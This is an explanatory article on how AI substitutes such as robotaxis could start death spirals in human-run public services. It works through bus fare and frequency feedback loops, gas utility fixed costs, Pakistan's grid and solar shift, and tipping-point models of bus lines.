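# Death spirals in human-run public services as AI substitutes draw users away

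## What a death spiral is and how AI could start one

In a death spiral, a service loses users, its managers respond by raising prices or cutting service, and that response drives more users away. Analysts have raised the possibility for electricity companies several times since the 1960s, according to *On the Dynamics of Distributed Energy Adoption* (2018). Transport researchers describe the same pattern in bus lines, sometimes calling it a "vicious cycle" or "doom spiral". AI could start a death spiral by giving people a new reason to leave. Software now drives taxis and answers questions that people once took to a clerk or an adviser, and some of the services that lose users to it are public ones that other people cannot do without.

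Suppose a city bus route carries 5,000 riders a day at an average fare of $2, bringing in $10,000. The route costs $20,000 a day to run, and the city pays the other half. If a fifth of the riders switch to robotaxis (self-driving taxis), fare income drops to $8,000 a day. The cost stays the same, because a bus carrying 32 people needs the same driver and depot as one carrying 40.

The city does not raise its payment, so the transit agency has to make up $2,000 a day, and it decides to run fewer buses. Alon Levy, in a comment under Pedestrian Observations' *Frequency-Ridership Spirals* (2019), estimates that about three-quarters of the cost of New York's buses varies with the amount of service. If the same is true here, only $15,000 of the agency's daily cost depends on how many buses it runs, and saving $2,000 means cancelling 13% of the trips. A bus that came every ten minutes now comes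 every eleven and a half.

The second round begins when some of the 4,000 remaining riders leave because of the longer wait. The agency loses their fares and cuts service again to cover the new shortfall. The size of that shortfall depends on how strongly riders react to cuts. Levy uses a loss of 0.4% of riders for each 1% cut in service. Redelmeier and El-Geneidy (2024), in *If You Cut It Will They Ride?*, found a much stronger reaction on 169 bus routes in Montreal, with a larger effect since the pandemic than before it. An Ottawa councillor's summary of their work on the Kitchissippi Ward website gives a loss of up to 15% of riders for a 10% cut. Here is what happens to the route under each figure.

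| Riders per day | 0.4% lost per 1% cut | 1.5% lost per 1% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| After a fifth switch | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| After the first service cut | 3,790 | 3,200 |
| After the second service cut | 3,740 | 2,610 |
| Where the route settles | about 3,700 | about 1,600 |

In both columns, robotaxis directly attract 20% of the route's riders. In the left-hand column there is barely a spiral, since the route loses 26% of its riders in total and ends with a bus every twelve minutes. In the right-hand column it loses two-thirds of them. The right-hand column is probably a bad case, because most of the earlier estimates that Levy collects lie between 0.3 and 1.1. *On bus ridership and frequency* (Berrebi, Joshi and Watkins, 2021), which followed stretches of route at four US agencies over time, also found that ridership changed proportionally less than frequency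 did.

The bus route in this example is a legacy service, an existing human-run service that competes with a newer substitute. The robotaxi is an AI substitute, an AI-based service that people use instead. Once a fifth of riders have switched, the city is in a state of partial adoption, in which many users have moved and others have not or cannot. A fixed cost is one that stays the same when the number of users falls. Nearly all of the route's $20,000 is fixed, since the route needs just as many drivers after losing eight passengers. The agency can cut most of this cost, but only by running fewer buses, which causes more riders to leave.

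Some of the people in the last row of the table are captive users, who cannot switch because of money, skill, disability, location or law. They may have no smartphone, need a ramp that the robotaxi lacks, or live outside its service area. *A model of the vicious cycle of a bus line* (Bar-Yosef, Martens and Benenson, 2012) describes a cycle that continues until only captive passengers still use the line. These passengers wait longer even though they did nothing to start the decline.

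### The argument in six premises

The fear about AI generalises the story of the bus route. It needs six things to be true.

1. Some users move to the AI substitute.
2. The provider's costs fall by less than its income.
3. The provider raises prices or cuts quality.
4. More users leave as a result.
5. Public money does not fill the gap.
6. Captive users end up worse off than before the substitute arrived.

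The companies that run robotaxis dispute the first premise, at least for transit. Waymo's *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) describes public transit and shared autonomous vehicles as complementary, and offers credit to riders who connect a Waymo trip with a train or bus. Waymo has an obvious interest in that view, but it is plausible, since a cheap ride to the station can attract train passengers who would otherwise have driven. *On the Interplay between Self-Driving Cars and Public Transportation* (2021) models Berlin and finds that autonomous ride-hailing could serve anywhere from 7% to 80% of all customers, and could either help transit or take riders from it, depending on market conditions and policy. The premise is therefore unsettled, but it already matters in practice, since Waymo's public service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless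 robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

Premise 2, on costs, has firmer support, though it applies more strongly to some services than others. Levy estimates that cutting service on Chicago's urban rail lines would affect only 15 to 20% of the rail workers, because the stations, track and signals need staff however many trains run. Gas is an extreme case. Davis and Hausman's *Who Will Pay for Legacy Utility Costs?* shows that US gas utilities add pipelines as they grow but rarely remove them as they shrink. Their revenue also falls proportionally less than their customer numbers, which is consistent with the remaining customers paying higher bills.

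Premise 3 concerns a decision, and a provider can decide otherwise. In 2021, with ridership still far below its old level, Montreal's transit operator restored its pre-pandemic timetable and announced that "supply is not being determined by demand, but by our moral obligation". It then ran into a $78 million deficit and made cuts. A provider can maintain service only while it has the money, so premise 3 depends heavily on premise 5, about public money. If taxpayers cover the shortfall, the spiral stops and the cost moves to the public budget. Whether they will keep covering it once many of them no longer ride is a political question.

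Premise 1 can strengthen premise 4, that worse service drives out more users. Montreal riders are probably quicker to leave now, according to McGill University's *‘Doom spiral’ a risk for public transit in post-pandemic era*, because many people invested in other ways of getting around during the pandemic. Cheap robotaxis would have the same effect on people who still ride the bus, because even longtime riders could switch by phone the week the timetable gets worse.

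Premise 6 is about whether captive users are worse off than they were before. It can be true even in a city where most people are better off because they switched to a ride they prefer. If the bus route collapses, the premise can still be false if someone provides captive users with another way to travel.

None of the well-measured cases involves AI. Montreal's buses lost riders to working from home and the pandemic. Labor Notes' *Can Transit Workers Escape the Death Spiral?* (2026) attributes the problem in the United States to remote work, long underfunding and the end of federal relief money. The gas utilities lost customers for reasons unrelated to software. By analogy, these cases are evidence about how providers, users and governments respond to a loss of users, whatever its cause, and so about premises 2 to 5. They provide very little evidence about how many users an AI substitute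 will attract. The analogy may also understate the effect of AI, since remote work was largely a single shock, whereas a substitute that gets cheaper every year would keep drawing users away.

### Declines that look like a death spiral

Many services lose users without entering a death spiral. Montreal's bus ridership fell by 13% between 2018 and 2019, though the operator had slightly increased frequency since 2017, so cuts in service across the network were not adding to the decline. One way to tell a steady decline from a spiral is to imagine the fare and timetable frozen. A steady decline would continue at much the same pace, but a spiral would stop after the original loss, because fare rises and service cuts cause the later losses.

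Health insurance plans can also enter a death spiral, but the cause is different. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) describes what happened to Harvard University's most generous health plan. In 1995 Harvard began to pay the same amount towards every plan, so employees who wanted a more expensive one had to pay the whole difference. The share of employees in the generous plan fell from about 20% to 15% and then to 9%, and those who left were younger and healthier than those who stayed. The insurer lost money on the sicker group that remained and raised the premium. By 1996 the employee's own charge for the family policy had risen from about $500 to over $2,000 a year. The university and the insurer then dropped the plan.

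Harvard's plan became more expensive per member because the members who stayed were sicker, whereas a bus becomes more expensive per rider because the same costs fall on fewer people, even if every rider is identical. The remedies differ, so an employer or regulator can rescue an insurance plan by paying it more for sicker members, while a bus route needs someone to pay for the empty seats. A bus service can have both problems if the remaining riders are mostly those on long, little-used routes or those who need the most help from staff.

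In provider-led withdrawal, the provider chooses to close a human service before its users have left. For example, a bank might shut a busy branch because an app costs less to run. Customers then switch to the app because the branch has gone, so the rise in app use is not evidence that they prefer it. The order of events usually distinguishes this from a death spiral, in which users leave first, as more than half the members of Harvard's plan did before it closed. AI makes provider-led withdrawal more tempting because the provider can introduce the substitute itself, for instance by replacing a telephone line with a chatbot. A subsidy for fixed costs helps a provider that wants to continue but cannot afford to, but it does little if the provider wants to stop.

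A government that underfunds a bus network and then points to the empty buses has deliberately caused a real death spiral. Labor Notes, which writes for union activists, calls the transit spiral "a dream scenario for privatizers" and says their method begins with cutting funding.

### Andrew Miller's two futures for transit

*Driving Automation and Transit*, an essay in Changing Lanes, describes how robotaxis could start a death spiral in public transit. Its author is Andrew Miller, a transport writer and co-author of *The End of Driving* (2025), a book on automated cars. The essay imagines a mid-sized North American city in 2035, five years after robotaxis arrived. Within a year of their arrival, robotaxis had attracted 15% of transit riders, mostly younger commuters and people fed up with limited evening and weekend service. Fare income fell while costs did not, so the agency cut weekend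 frequencies and evening routes. That sent more riders to robotaxis and forced more cuts. Wealthier riders left, and transit became a welfare service and lost political support. Miller also describes an alternative, but he calls this future the default unless cities act to prevent it.

Miller's scenario contains all six premises in one paragraph. He says North American agencies typically recover 40 to 50% of their operating costs from fares, so if fares fall in step with riders, losing 15% of riders would leave a budget gap of roughly 7%. Agencies have survived larger gaps. In his scenario, the gap becomes a spiral because the resulting cuts do serious damage and politicians lose interest, but he gives no measurements for that part.

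He does not expect collapse. If robotaxis drew 30% of the roughly 700,000 weekday trips on San Francisco's two main transit systems, they would add 210,000 trips a day to the streets, and he expects cities to respond to such congestion with charges or restrictions. In his scenario, ridership then settles at "perhaps 60%" of its old level. Buses that came every ten minutes come every twenty, a downtown robotaxi ride at rush hour costs $15 to $20, and many people travel less. Trains and buses with their own right of way run much as before. Fares stay low, so the damage comes from worse service.

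The alternative is for the legacy service to use the same technology to cut its own costs. Miller puts driver compensation at about 60% of a transit agency's operating expenses. He proposes that agencies automate their busy bus routes and replace weak feeder routes with small driverless shuttles that serve only the area around a station. He insists on that limit because a shuttle that goes from any address to any other is hard to fill, and each new passenger costs nearly as much to carry as the last.

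His other option is for the government to pay private robotaxi companies to make the trips it wants. His example is a wheelchair user in a poor neighbourhood who calls an accessible vehicle at eleven at night. The rider pays $4. The government adds $5 for the neighbourhood, $3 for the hour and $8 for the accessible vehicle, so the company receives $20, compared with about $40 for a trip on the special transport that agencies now run for disabled people. This scheme would mean that a rider who is close to the textbook captive user is no longer captive.

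The sums are illustrative, and the weak point is that an $8 payment may not persuade a company to buy and run accessible vehicles at all. Timing is also a problem. When Miller wrote, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week across four cities; by September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Miller concedes that his better future requires agencies "to move faster and more decisively than public institutions typically can".

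## Fixed costs and rising prices

The bus agency in the earlier example kept its fare at $2 and ran fewer buses. It could instead have kept every bus running and raised the fare. The arithmetic of a fare increase is simpler, and it also applies to gas, electricity and post, where customers notice prices more than schedules.

Suppose a bus network with no subsidy sells 10,000 trips a day. It costs $16,000 a day to run however many people ride, and each trip adds $0.40 for cleaning, ticketing and a little fuel. To break even, the agency must charge every rider that $0.40 plus an equal share of the $16,000, which is $1.60. The fare is therefore $2. For a fixed cost F, a cost per use c and a number of uses N, the break-even price is

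p = c + F/N

If 1% of riders leave, the share F/N goes up by about 1%, or 1.6 cents, which is 0.8% of the fare. The number of riders who leave because of that increase depends on the price elasticity, the percentage fall in use for each 1% rise in price. At an elasticity of 0.4, a 0.8% increase drives away 0.32% of riders. Each loss of riders therefore returns as a further loss about a third as large. That returning share is the loop gain, G. With e for the elasticity, it is

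G = e × (p − c)/p

The fraction (p − c)/p is the share of the price that pays for fixed costs. When each additional user adds almost no cost, this share is close to 1, and the service's loop gain is nearly as high as its elasticity.

The second loss raises the fare again, causing a third loss 0.32 times the size of the second. The total loss is 1/(1 − G) times the first, or 1.47 times here. This is a spiral in the strict sense, but a mild one. If robotaxis take 10% of the riders, the network loses about 14.7% in total, and the fare settles at about $2.27.

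With an elasticity of 1.1, the loop gain is 0.88 and the multiplier is 8.3, so an initial 1% loss of riders grows to more than 8%. For a 10% loss the formula gives 83%, which is too optimistic because the formula is accurate only for small losses. If the elasticity stays at 1.1 whatever the fare, the agency's best fare after a 10% loss is $4.40, which raises about $15,100 a day towards the fixed cost of $16,000. No fare balances the budget, so the network needs a subsidy or has to close. The largest initial loss it could survive without a subsidy is just under 5%.

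When elasticity exceeds 1.25, the loop gain exceeds 1 and the $2 fare is no longer stable. Any increase drives away so many riders that the agency collects less towards its fixed cost, and its shortfall grows. The agency would do better to cut the fare, although even the best fare may not cover its costs.

### What a substitute and a subsidy do to the loop

A substitute draws some riders away at first and makes the rest more likely to leave when fares rise, which raises the elasticity of demand. If robotaxis take 10% of riders and double the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.8, the total loss of riders is about 27%, compared with 14.7% if the elasticity stays at 0.4.

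Real riders do not all respond equally to fare increases. Those with the best alternatives leave first, so the people who remain are less and less likely to respond to the next increase, and the spiral eventually ends when only captive users, who cannot switch, are left. Suppose captive users make 2,000 of the 10,000 daily trips. When everyone else has gone, the fare is $0.40 plus $8, or $8.40. That fare is stable, but some captive users will be unable to pay it and will stay home.

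Cairo, Illinois, is close to this end point. Davis and Hausman quote news coverage in which the managers of its utility said they were running a system built for 20,000 people in a town of about 2,500. The coverage also describes high bills as a way of life there.

A subsidy lowers the loop gain because it reduces the part of the price that pays for fixed costs. If the city pays half of the $16,000 in fixed costs, the fare starts at $1.20, of which $0.80 covers the other half. The table compares the network with and without that subsidy after robotaxis take the first 10% of riders.

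| Price elasticity | Loop gain, no subsidy | Total loss, no subsidy | Loop gain, half subsidised | Total loss, half subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 11.9% | 0.13 | 11.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 14.7% | 0.27 | 13.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.67 | 30% |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | no fare breaks even | 0.73 | about 40% |

The subsidy decides whether the network survives when riders are sensitive to price, but it hardly matters when they are not. The figures assume that the city pays a fixed sum each day. If it instead paid $0.80 per trip, the fare would still start at $1.20, but the city's total payment would shrink as riders left. At an elasticity of 0.4, the loop gain would be 0.53, worse than with no subsidy.

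A provider can also charge some users more than others. Economists' rule for this is to put the largest mark-ups on the people whose use responds least to price. *Price Discrimination Limits in Relation to the Death Spiral* (Henderson, 1986) cites the rule and adds that utilities seldom follow it. The rule wastes the least, but on a bus network it would put the heaviest charge on captive users, much as the spiral does. Henderson and Guldmann (1986) accept some price discrimination in the gas industry to recover fixed costs, but warn that beyond certain limits it tends to bring on a death spiral.

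### Where real services fall on the scale

*The Demand for Public Transport*, a British review by Balcombe, Mackett, Paulley and colleagues (2004), gives the best-known figures for buses. It puts the average fare elasticity at about 0.4 in the short run and 1.0 in the long run, as people change jobs, move house or buy a car (the second and third rows of the table). Public bus networks usually receive a subsidy, so the subsidised columns fit them better. On those figures, a network that loses 10% of its riders and responds only by raising fares would lose about 14% in total at first and 30% over a decade or more. The estimates predate robotaxis, which would probably raise both elasticities.

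*Analysis of Postal Price Elasticities* (US Postal Service Office of Inspector General, 2013) found that demand for mail was still inelastic, meaning that a given percentage increase in price reduced volume by a smaller percentage.

Gas demand responds even less to price. The elasticities that Davis and Hausman collect for American homes and businesses run from about 0.1 to 0.3. They also assume that when an average customer leaves, the utility saves about 60% of what it spent on that customer, mostly by buying less gas, while the other 40% remains. An elasticity of 0.2 then gives a loop gain of only 0.08, so a 10% loss of customers would grow to about 10.9%. The cost of the pipes is fixed, but the savings on gas weaken the loop.

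### What US gas utilities did when customers left

The model assumes that fixed costs remain when customers leave, and that the remaining customers pay them. Davis and Hausman tested both assumptions using data on about 1,300 American gas utilities a year from 1997 to 2019. They took customer numbers and revenue from one federal census and miles of pipeline from another. Shrinkage was common, and about 250 utilities lost customers for five or more years in a row.

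They related each year's percentage change in customers to the changes in pipeline and in revenue, estimating growth and decline separately. They left out one-year blips and any jump large enough to suggest a merger. From revenue they subtracted what the utility spent on gas, which leaves the money for pipes, staff and investors. They also controlled for the weather and average gas use per customer.

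Davis and Hausman found that utilities added 3.9% more pipeline when their number of residential customers grew by 10%, but removed none when it fell by 10%. The estimate of no removal is precise. Revenue rose by 10% when the number of customers grew by 10%, but fell by only about 5% when it dropped by 10%, so the remaining customers made up roughly half of the lost revenue through higher bills. Davis and Hausman cannot say whether the utilities saved the other half in costs or their owners lost it.

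The revenue estimate is much less certain than the pipeline estimate, with a margin of error ranging from a fall of about 1% to 9%. It also becomes too imprecise to use when Davis and Hausman restrict the sample to investor-owned or larger utilities, because most of those were growing.

Davis and Hausman then used these estimates to predict how bills would change if many homes switched from gas to electric heating. If 20% of customers left, the others would pay around $40 more a year, and if 40% left, $115 more. The increase accelerates because each departure leaves fewer people to share the cost. The predictions leave out any further departures caused by the higher bills, although Davis and Hausman expect some. That effect looks small, since an extra $115 is about 16% of what a utility spends on an average customer, and at an elasticity of 0.2 it would reduce gas use by a further 3% or so.

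The historical data provide almost no evidence on whether higher prices drive out more customers. Customer numbers fell mainly because towns lost population, as in Birmingham, Alabama, and people who move away for work are not reacting to gas prices. The data are strong evidence that costs remain after customers leave, and reasonable evidence that prices then rise.

The shift from gas heating to heat pumps may soon provide evidence of a death spiral. In *New Research Finds Century-Old Regulatory Framework Constrains Uptake of New Technologies*, the advocacy group Future of Heat Initiative reports that US gas bills are now rising faster than electricity bills. Its policy director, a former chair of the Massachusetts utility regulator, says that costs are climbing while customers use less and less gas. That is consistent with a death spiral, but bills could also be rising because utilities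 are spending more on their pipes.

### The "utility death spiral" that did not arrive

Electricity companies were expected to be the clearest case of a death spiral. A household with solar panels buys less power from the grid, but the wires cost as much as before. The company raises its rates, which makes panels a better deal for the neighbours. Costello and Hemphill (2014) review warnings of this kind, including one commentator's remark that the spiral could spread faster than a "zombie plague". They contrast these warnings with the view of Wall Street analysts, who thought that solar could erode utilities' profits but that the problem was not yet serious.

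The analysts were right about the United States. In 2022, Davis and Hausman still treated "grid defection", in which households with panels and batteries disconnect altogether, as a future scenario. Most homes with panels need the grid after dark, so they remain customers, and a regulator can change what they pay. According to research Davis and Hausman cite, rooftop solar did shift some of the fixed costs onto low-income customers, especially in places like California where the price of power is far above the cost of supplying it.

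### Pakistan's grid

Pakistan now has the conditions that the American forecasters had in mind. *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that grid prices rose by about 155% between 2021 and 2024, as the government withdrew subsidies under conditions set by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and passed fuel costs on to consumers. Under "take-or-pay" contracts, the country must also pay power plants whether or not it uses their electricity, a fixed cost of more than 2 trillion rupees (about $7 billion) in 2024. Meanwhile, the price of imported solar panels fell from $0.35 a watt in 2017 to about $0.08 in 2025. Large users were paying 10 to 18 US cents a unit for grid power, while power from a rooftop system cost about 5.

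Many customers left the grid, at least in part. Grid sales fell by 11% between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, according to The News' *Grid electricity sales fall 11pc over three years* (2026), which summarises a report by the think tank Renewables First. Small-scale solar generated the equivalent of 46% of grid sales in 2025. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay report that 88% of high-spending households have solar, compared with 38% of low-spending ones. By December 2024 the government estimated that solar owners who sold power back to the grid had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto other customers.

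Official projections also show the price rising as sales fall. The agency that buys power for the distribution companies expects a unit to cost 27.3 rupees in 2027, including 14.7 rupees for capacity, according to Geo News' *Power purchase price may rise to Rs27.3 per unit in 2027* (2026). In a scenario with slower demand growth, sales are 1.6% lower and the price is 0.9% higher. Each 1% of lost sales therefore adds almost 0.6% to the price, although the scenario also changes some assumptions about capacity costs. On these figures the loop gain is nearly 0.6 times the elasticity, so it would exceed 1 only if the elasticity were above about 1.7. The power minister puts the fixed share of generation costs higher, at 75%, which lowers that threshold to about 1.3.

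Pakistan's price rises do not establish the price elasticity of demand for grid power, because cheaper solar panels and a slowdown in industry also reduced sales during the same years.

The average tariff, including taxes, fell from 53.04 rupees a unit in March 2024 to 44.28 in March 2026, and the industrial tariff fell by 29%, according to Power Division figures reported in Geo News' *Nepra hikes power tariff by Rs1.19 per unit across country* (2026). Charges have since risen again, which the division blames on fuel prices after the war between Iran and the United States. Prices would not fall for two years in an unbroken death spiral. Grid demand also grew by 1.7% in the 2025 fiscal year while the number of consumers grew by 5.3%, so people are mostly keeping their connection but buying less from the grid.

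The government has cut the fixed cost and lowered the price, as the model recommends. It ended contracts for about 2,829 megawatts of unused capacity, which the regulator, NEPRA, estimated could save over 900 billion rupees over time, according to Geo News' *Discos' performance piles Rs397bn onto circular debt in FY24-25*. One distributor told NEPRA (2025) that its sales had improved because of a tariff cut of 7.7 rupees a unit and because factories had moved from their own generators to the grid. Another distributor was still losing farm customers to solar.

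*New power tariff to deter solar shift* (Rana, 2026) describes a 2026 government plan, shared with the IMF, to raise fixed charges for industrial users and lower the price of each unit. Factories that use more than half of their approved load would pay less per unit, while those that keep a connection mainly as a backup would pay more. Fixed charges can already make up most of a small bill. Rana cites an industrial user in Karachi who paid 8,158 rupees for four units of electricity. The Power Division says the new tariff would be optional and hopes it will add about 1,000 megawatts of demand within a year.

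A fixed charge stops a factory from avoiding its share of the grid's costs by buying less power, but not by disconnecting. Davis and Hausman point out that customers who leave altogether create the same shortfall even where the utility recovers its fixed costs through fixed fees. A factory that already has panels, and could afford batteries or a gas generator, would have more reason to disconnect as the charge rose.

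## Falling service quality and tipping points

On the bus route that lost a fifth of its riders to robotaxis, the fare stayed at $2, and longer waits alone drove more riders away. In 1972 the economist Herbert Mohring analysed how more riders justify more frequent buses, which shorten everyone's wait. Economists call this the Mohring effect, and it works in reverse when riders leave.

### Why fewer riders mean longer waits

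Mohring looked for the timetable that keeps the combined cost of the buses and of the passengers' time as low as possible. In the simplest version, passengers turn up at random and wait, on average, half the interval between buses. With N passengers an hour who value an hour of waiting at w, and f buses an hour that cost c each to run, the total hourly cost is

cf + Nw/(2f)

and the frequency that minimises it is

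f = √(Nw/2c)

This is the square-root rule. *The Mohring Effect* (Silva, 2019) reports that researchers have extended it in several directions and found it fairly robust.

On a hypothetical bus route with 48 passengers an hour, where each bus trip costs $60 and passengers value their waiting time at $10 an hour, the combined cost of buses and waiting is lowest at two buses an hour. The average wait is then 15 minutes, and the combined cost is $5 per passenger. If the number of passengers doubles, the best frequency rises to 2.8 buses an hour and the wait falls to under 11 minutes. If the number instead halves to 24, the best frequency falls to 1.4 buses an hour, the wait grows to 21 minutes, and the cost per passenger rises to about $7. Even without a budget crisis or a mistake, the operator cuts service when riders leave because fewer people benefit from each bus.

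The effect is strongest where buses are already infrequent. Silva points out that the average wait is one minute at 30 buses an hour, so a busy route can lose many riders before anyone notices a longer wait. On an evening or suburban route, people notice after fewer riders have left.

Real agencies behave roughly as the rule predicts. *Crowding controls the scaling of bus frequency with demand* (Patwardhan, Erkol and colleagues, 2026) compares about 3,000 bus routes in 19 metropolitan areas. In all but two of them, frequency rose in proportion to ridership, adjusted for trip length, raised to a power between 1/2 (the square-root rule) and 2/3. The paper attributes powers above 1/2 to crowding, because a full bus forces some people to wait for the next one. At these powers, a route that lost a fifth of its riders would lose 11 to 14% of its buses. Because the comparison is between routes in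 the same city, it is only indirect evidence of how an agency treats a shrinking route, but the pattern held in Boston and Chicago through ten years of large changes in ridership.

### A bus line with two stable states

Bar-Yosef and colleagues built a model that follows a single bus line quarter by quarter. Captive users always ride. Everyone else stops riding if the interval between buses is longer than the maximum wait they will accept. Each quarter the operator runs just enough buses to carry the current riders, at 50 to a bus, so if half the riders leave, the interval doubles.

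Let X be the share of potential passengers who ride this quarter, g the captive share, and T the interval if everyone rode. The interval this quarter is T/X, and the share who ride next quarter is

X(next) = g + (1 − g) × W(T/X)

where W is the fraction of non-captive people who are willing to wait that long. The model takes W from a survey that asked bus users how long they would wait for a free transfer between two operators. Only 10% would wait more than 15 minutes, and 3% more than 20.

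In a simple example, a fifth of a bus line's potential passengers are captive, and a bus would come every five minutes if everyone rode. When a third of potential passengers ride, a bus comes every 15 minutes. About 10% of the non-captive passengers will accept that wait, so the share riding next quarter is 20% plus a tenth of 80%, or 28%. The interval grows to 18 minutes, and the share falls to about 24% and then 22%. It settles at about 21%, with a bus every 24 minutes and almost nobody on board except captive users.

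The same line can also settle at a much higher level of ridership. With 1,250 potential passengers, 20% of them captive, the model has stable states at 21% and 86% ridership and a tipping point at about 44%. Ridership that starts above the tipping point rises to 86% as better service attracts more riders, and ridership that starts below it falls to 21%. The loop gain is below 1 at each stable state and above 1 at the tipping point. Captive users wait about four times as long in the low state as in the high one.

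The outcome depends on how many people could use the line and how many of them are captive.

| Potential passengers | Captive share | Where the line settles |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 1,100 | 20% | Low state only |
| About 1,100 to 1,700 | 20% | Low or high, depending on where it starts |
| Over about 1,700 | 20% | High state only |
| 1,250 | Above about 43% | High state only |

A tipping point can make a temporary loss permanent. If a long strike cuts ridership on the 1,250-passenger line from 86% to 40%, the line keeps declining after the strike ends. Adding a bus or two does not help, because the operator has to get past the tipping point in one step. Bar-Yosef and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy could pay for that step and then shrink. They cite Berlin, whose operator ran more buses on its main lines and fewer on minor ones, and gained passengers and revenue. Berlin's buses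 remained heavily subsidised, so nobody knows whether the busier lines would have kept their riders without the subsidy.

Smaller buses can remove the low state, because the same riders then justify more departures. In the model, a line with 500 potential passengers, 20% of them captive, has only the low state if each bus carries 50 passengers, both states if it carries 22, and only the high state if it carries 15. This calculation ignores operating costs, and unless the buses are driverless, a small one needs a driver just as a large one does.

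### An AI substitute in the model

The model dates from 2013 and does not include AI, so applying it to robotaxis is an inference. The simplest way is to treat a new AI substitute as a fall in the share of captive riders, since some people who had no alternative to the bus now have one. Bar-Yosef and colleagues reason the same way about rising incomes and car ownership.

If half of the 1,250 potential passengers are captive, the line has only the high state, and it recovers from any temporary loss. If robotaxis reduce the captive share to 20%, the high state remains, at 86%, so the line does not collapse. But there is now also a low state, and the next pandemic or budget crisis could push the line into it. Ridership figures would give little warning of this.

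A line with 1,000 potential passengers is worse off because the same fall in the captive share leaves only the low state, so ridership falls to that level without any further shock. The 200 people who are still captive get about four buses, while the line would need 20 if everyone rode.

Robotaxis probably do more than reduce the share of captive riders. Someone who can summon a car in five minutes may also become less willing to wait 12 minutes for a bus, which would raise the tipping point.

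### What the model leaves out

The model covers one line, so it has no transfers. In a real network, a rider who gives up on a feeder bus may also stop taking the train it connects to, so the decline can spread. A network also gives the agency more options, such as moving buses from a line it cannot save to one near its tipping point.

Only waiting time changes in the model, while fares, comfort and the cost of driving stay the same. The model also assumes that passengers arrive at the stop without checking a timetable. Phones that show when the next bus is due let people wait at home, which is less unpleasant, so the model probably overstates the damage from less frequent buses.

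Traffic can create a second loop, in addition to the one in which falling ridership leads to service cuts. *Congestive mode-switching and economies of scale on a bus route* (Pandey and Lehe, 2024) shows that when bus riders switch to cars, the extra traffic slows the buses. Each bus then takes longer to complete its route, so buses come less often even if the agency runs just as many, and more riders switch. Pandey and Lehe find both loops in the decline of American streetcars, which lost passengers to cars and then got stuck behind them. Robotaxis could also start the second loop, since they use the same roads, but a bus with its own lane would avoid it.

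The operator in the model seeks profit and keeps every bus equally full, so it cuts service in proportion to ridership. The agencies that Patwardhan and colleagues studied seem to cut less than that. As ridership falls from 86% to 21%, the proportional rule makes the interval between buses four times as long, but a rule that sets service by the square root of ridership only doubles it. A public agency that follows something like the square-root rule would be less likely to have a low state at all.

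The operator also matches buses to current riders without allowing for how they will react to the new timetable. *Stretching resources* (2015) reports that real agencies often set frequencies this way. An operator that anticipated the reaction might never start the spiral, and this possibility is at the centre of a dispute about the Mohring effect.

### Van Reeven's objection

Economists use the Mohring effect to justify subsidies. Each new rider helps shorten other people's waits but gets no reward for it, so a fare that covers the full cost of the buses keeps too many people away. Mohring's figures for Minneapolis-Saint Paul implied a subsidy of 57% of the bus company's operating costs.

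Peran van Reeven disputed this in *Subsidisation of Urban Public Transport and the Mohring Effect* (2008). He argued that a monopoly operator that takes riders' reactions into account has reason to run frequent buses, because people will pay more for a shorter wait. In his model, the operator runs at least as many buses without a subsidy as would be best for society.

Basso and Jara-Díaz (2010), in *The Case for Subsidisation of Urban Public Transport and the Mohring Effect*, traced van Reeven's result to an assumption that all travellers value the trip equally. In his model, either everyone rides or nobody does, so the operator can raise the fare without losing any passengers until it loses them all. When they changed only that assumption, letting some people value the trip more than others, the operator raised the fare, carried fewer people and ran fewer buses. By their equations, it runs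 less than 71% of the best number of buses. Savage and Small (2010), in *A Comment on 'Subsidisation of Urban Public Transport and the Mohring Effect'*, made a similar criticism.

Van Reeven defended his position in *Oversupply or Undersupply in a Public Transport Monopoly?* (Karamychev and van Reeven, 2010), which showed that a monopoly can still run too many buses if travellers differ only a little in what they would pay. In *Monopoly, subsidies and the Mohring effect* (2011), Gómez-Lobo accepts that this is possible but considers it nearly irrelevant to policy, because few cities leave their buses to an unregulated monopoly. He finds that frequency is always too low without a subsidy when a single operator runs the service and a regulator sets the fare. That arrangement is more common in rich countries, so the Mohring effect remains a good argument for subsidy there.

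### How strongly riders respond to frequency

The loop gain through quality is the percentage by which the agency cuts service for each 1% of riders it loses, multiplied by the frequency elasticity (the percentage of riders who leave for each 1% cut in service). The table combines three estimates of the elasticity with three ways of cutting service.

| Frequency elasticity | Square-root rule (0.5% cut) | Upper end in the 19 areas (0.67% cut) | Buses kept equally full (1% cut) |
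|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Miami, after the pandemic) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 (Montreal, before) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 (Montreal, after) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If Montreal's figures are right, an agency that cuts service enough to keep its buses equally full as riders leave will cause a death spiral, and even one that cuts less will come close. If Miami's are right, the feedback between service cuts and lost riders has little effect.

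The Montreal figures come from Redelmeier and El-Geneidy, who compared 2017–2019 with June 2022 to January 2023. The figures are probably too high because the method uses not only changes within each route over time but also, in part, differences between routes, and busy routes have more buses and more riders for many reasons besides the timetable. Berrebi and colleagues got their low estimate by following the same stretches of route over time. When they compared different stretches instead, ridership seemed very sensitive to frequency. Redelmeier and El-Geneidy also acknowledge that agencies cut routes that have already lost riders, though they expect their method to correct for most of this.

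The Miami figures come from *Analyzing the Impact of Service Frequency and On-time Performance on Transit Ridership* (Lyu and Yan, 2025), which followed bus routes month by month. Before the pandemic, a 1% longer interval between buses reduced ridership by 0.10 to 0.19%, depending on the time of day. Between July 2021 and July 2023, the reduction was 0.20 to 0.32%, except in the early evening, when the study found no clear effect. The later figures apply to a route whose buses are always on time. At Miami's average punctuality, the same equations give only about 0.1 to 0.2%. These estimates are probably too low to apply to a death spiral, because they capture riders' response within a couple of months, and the long-run response may be larger, as it is for fares.

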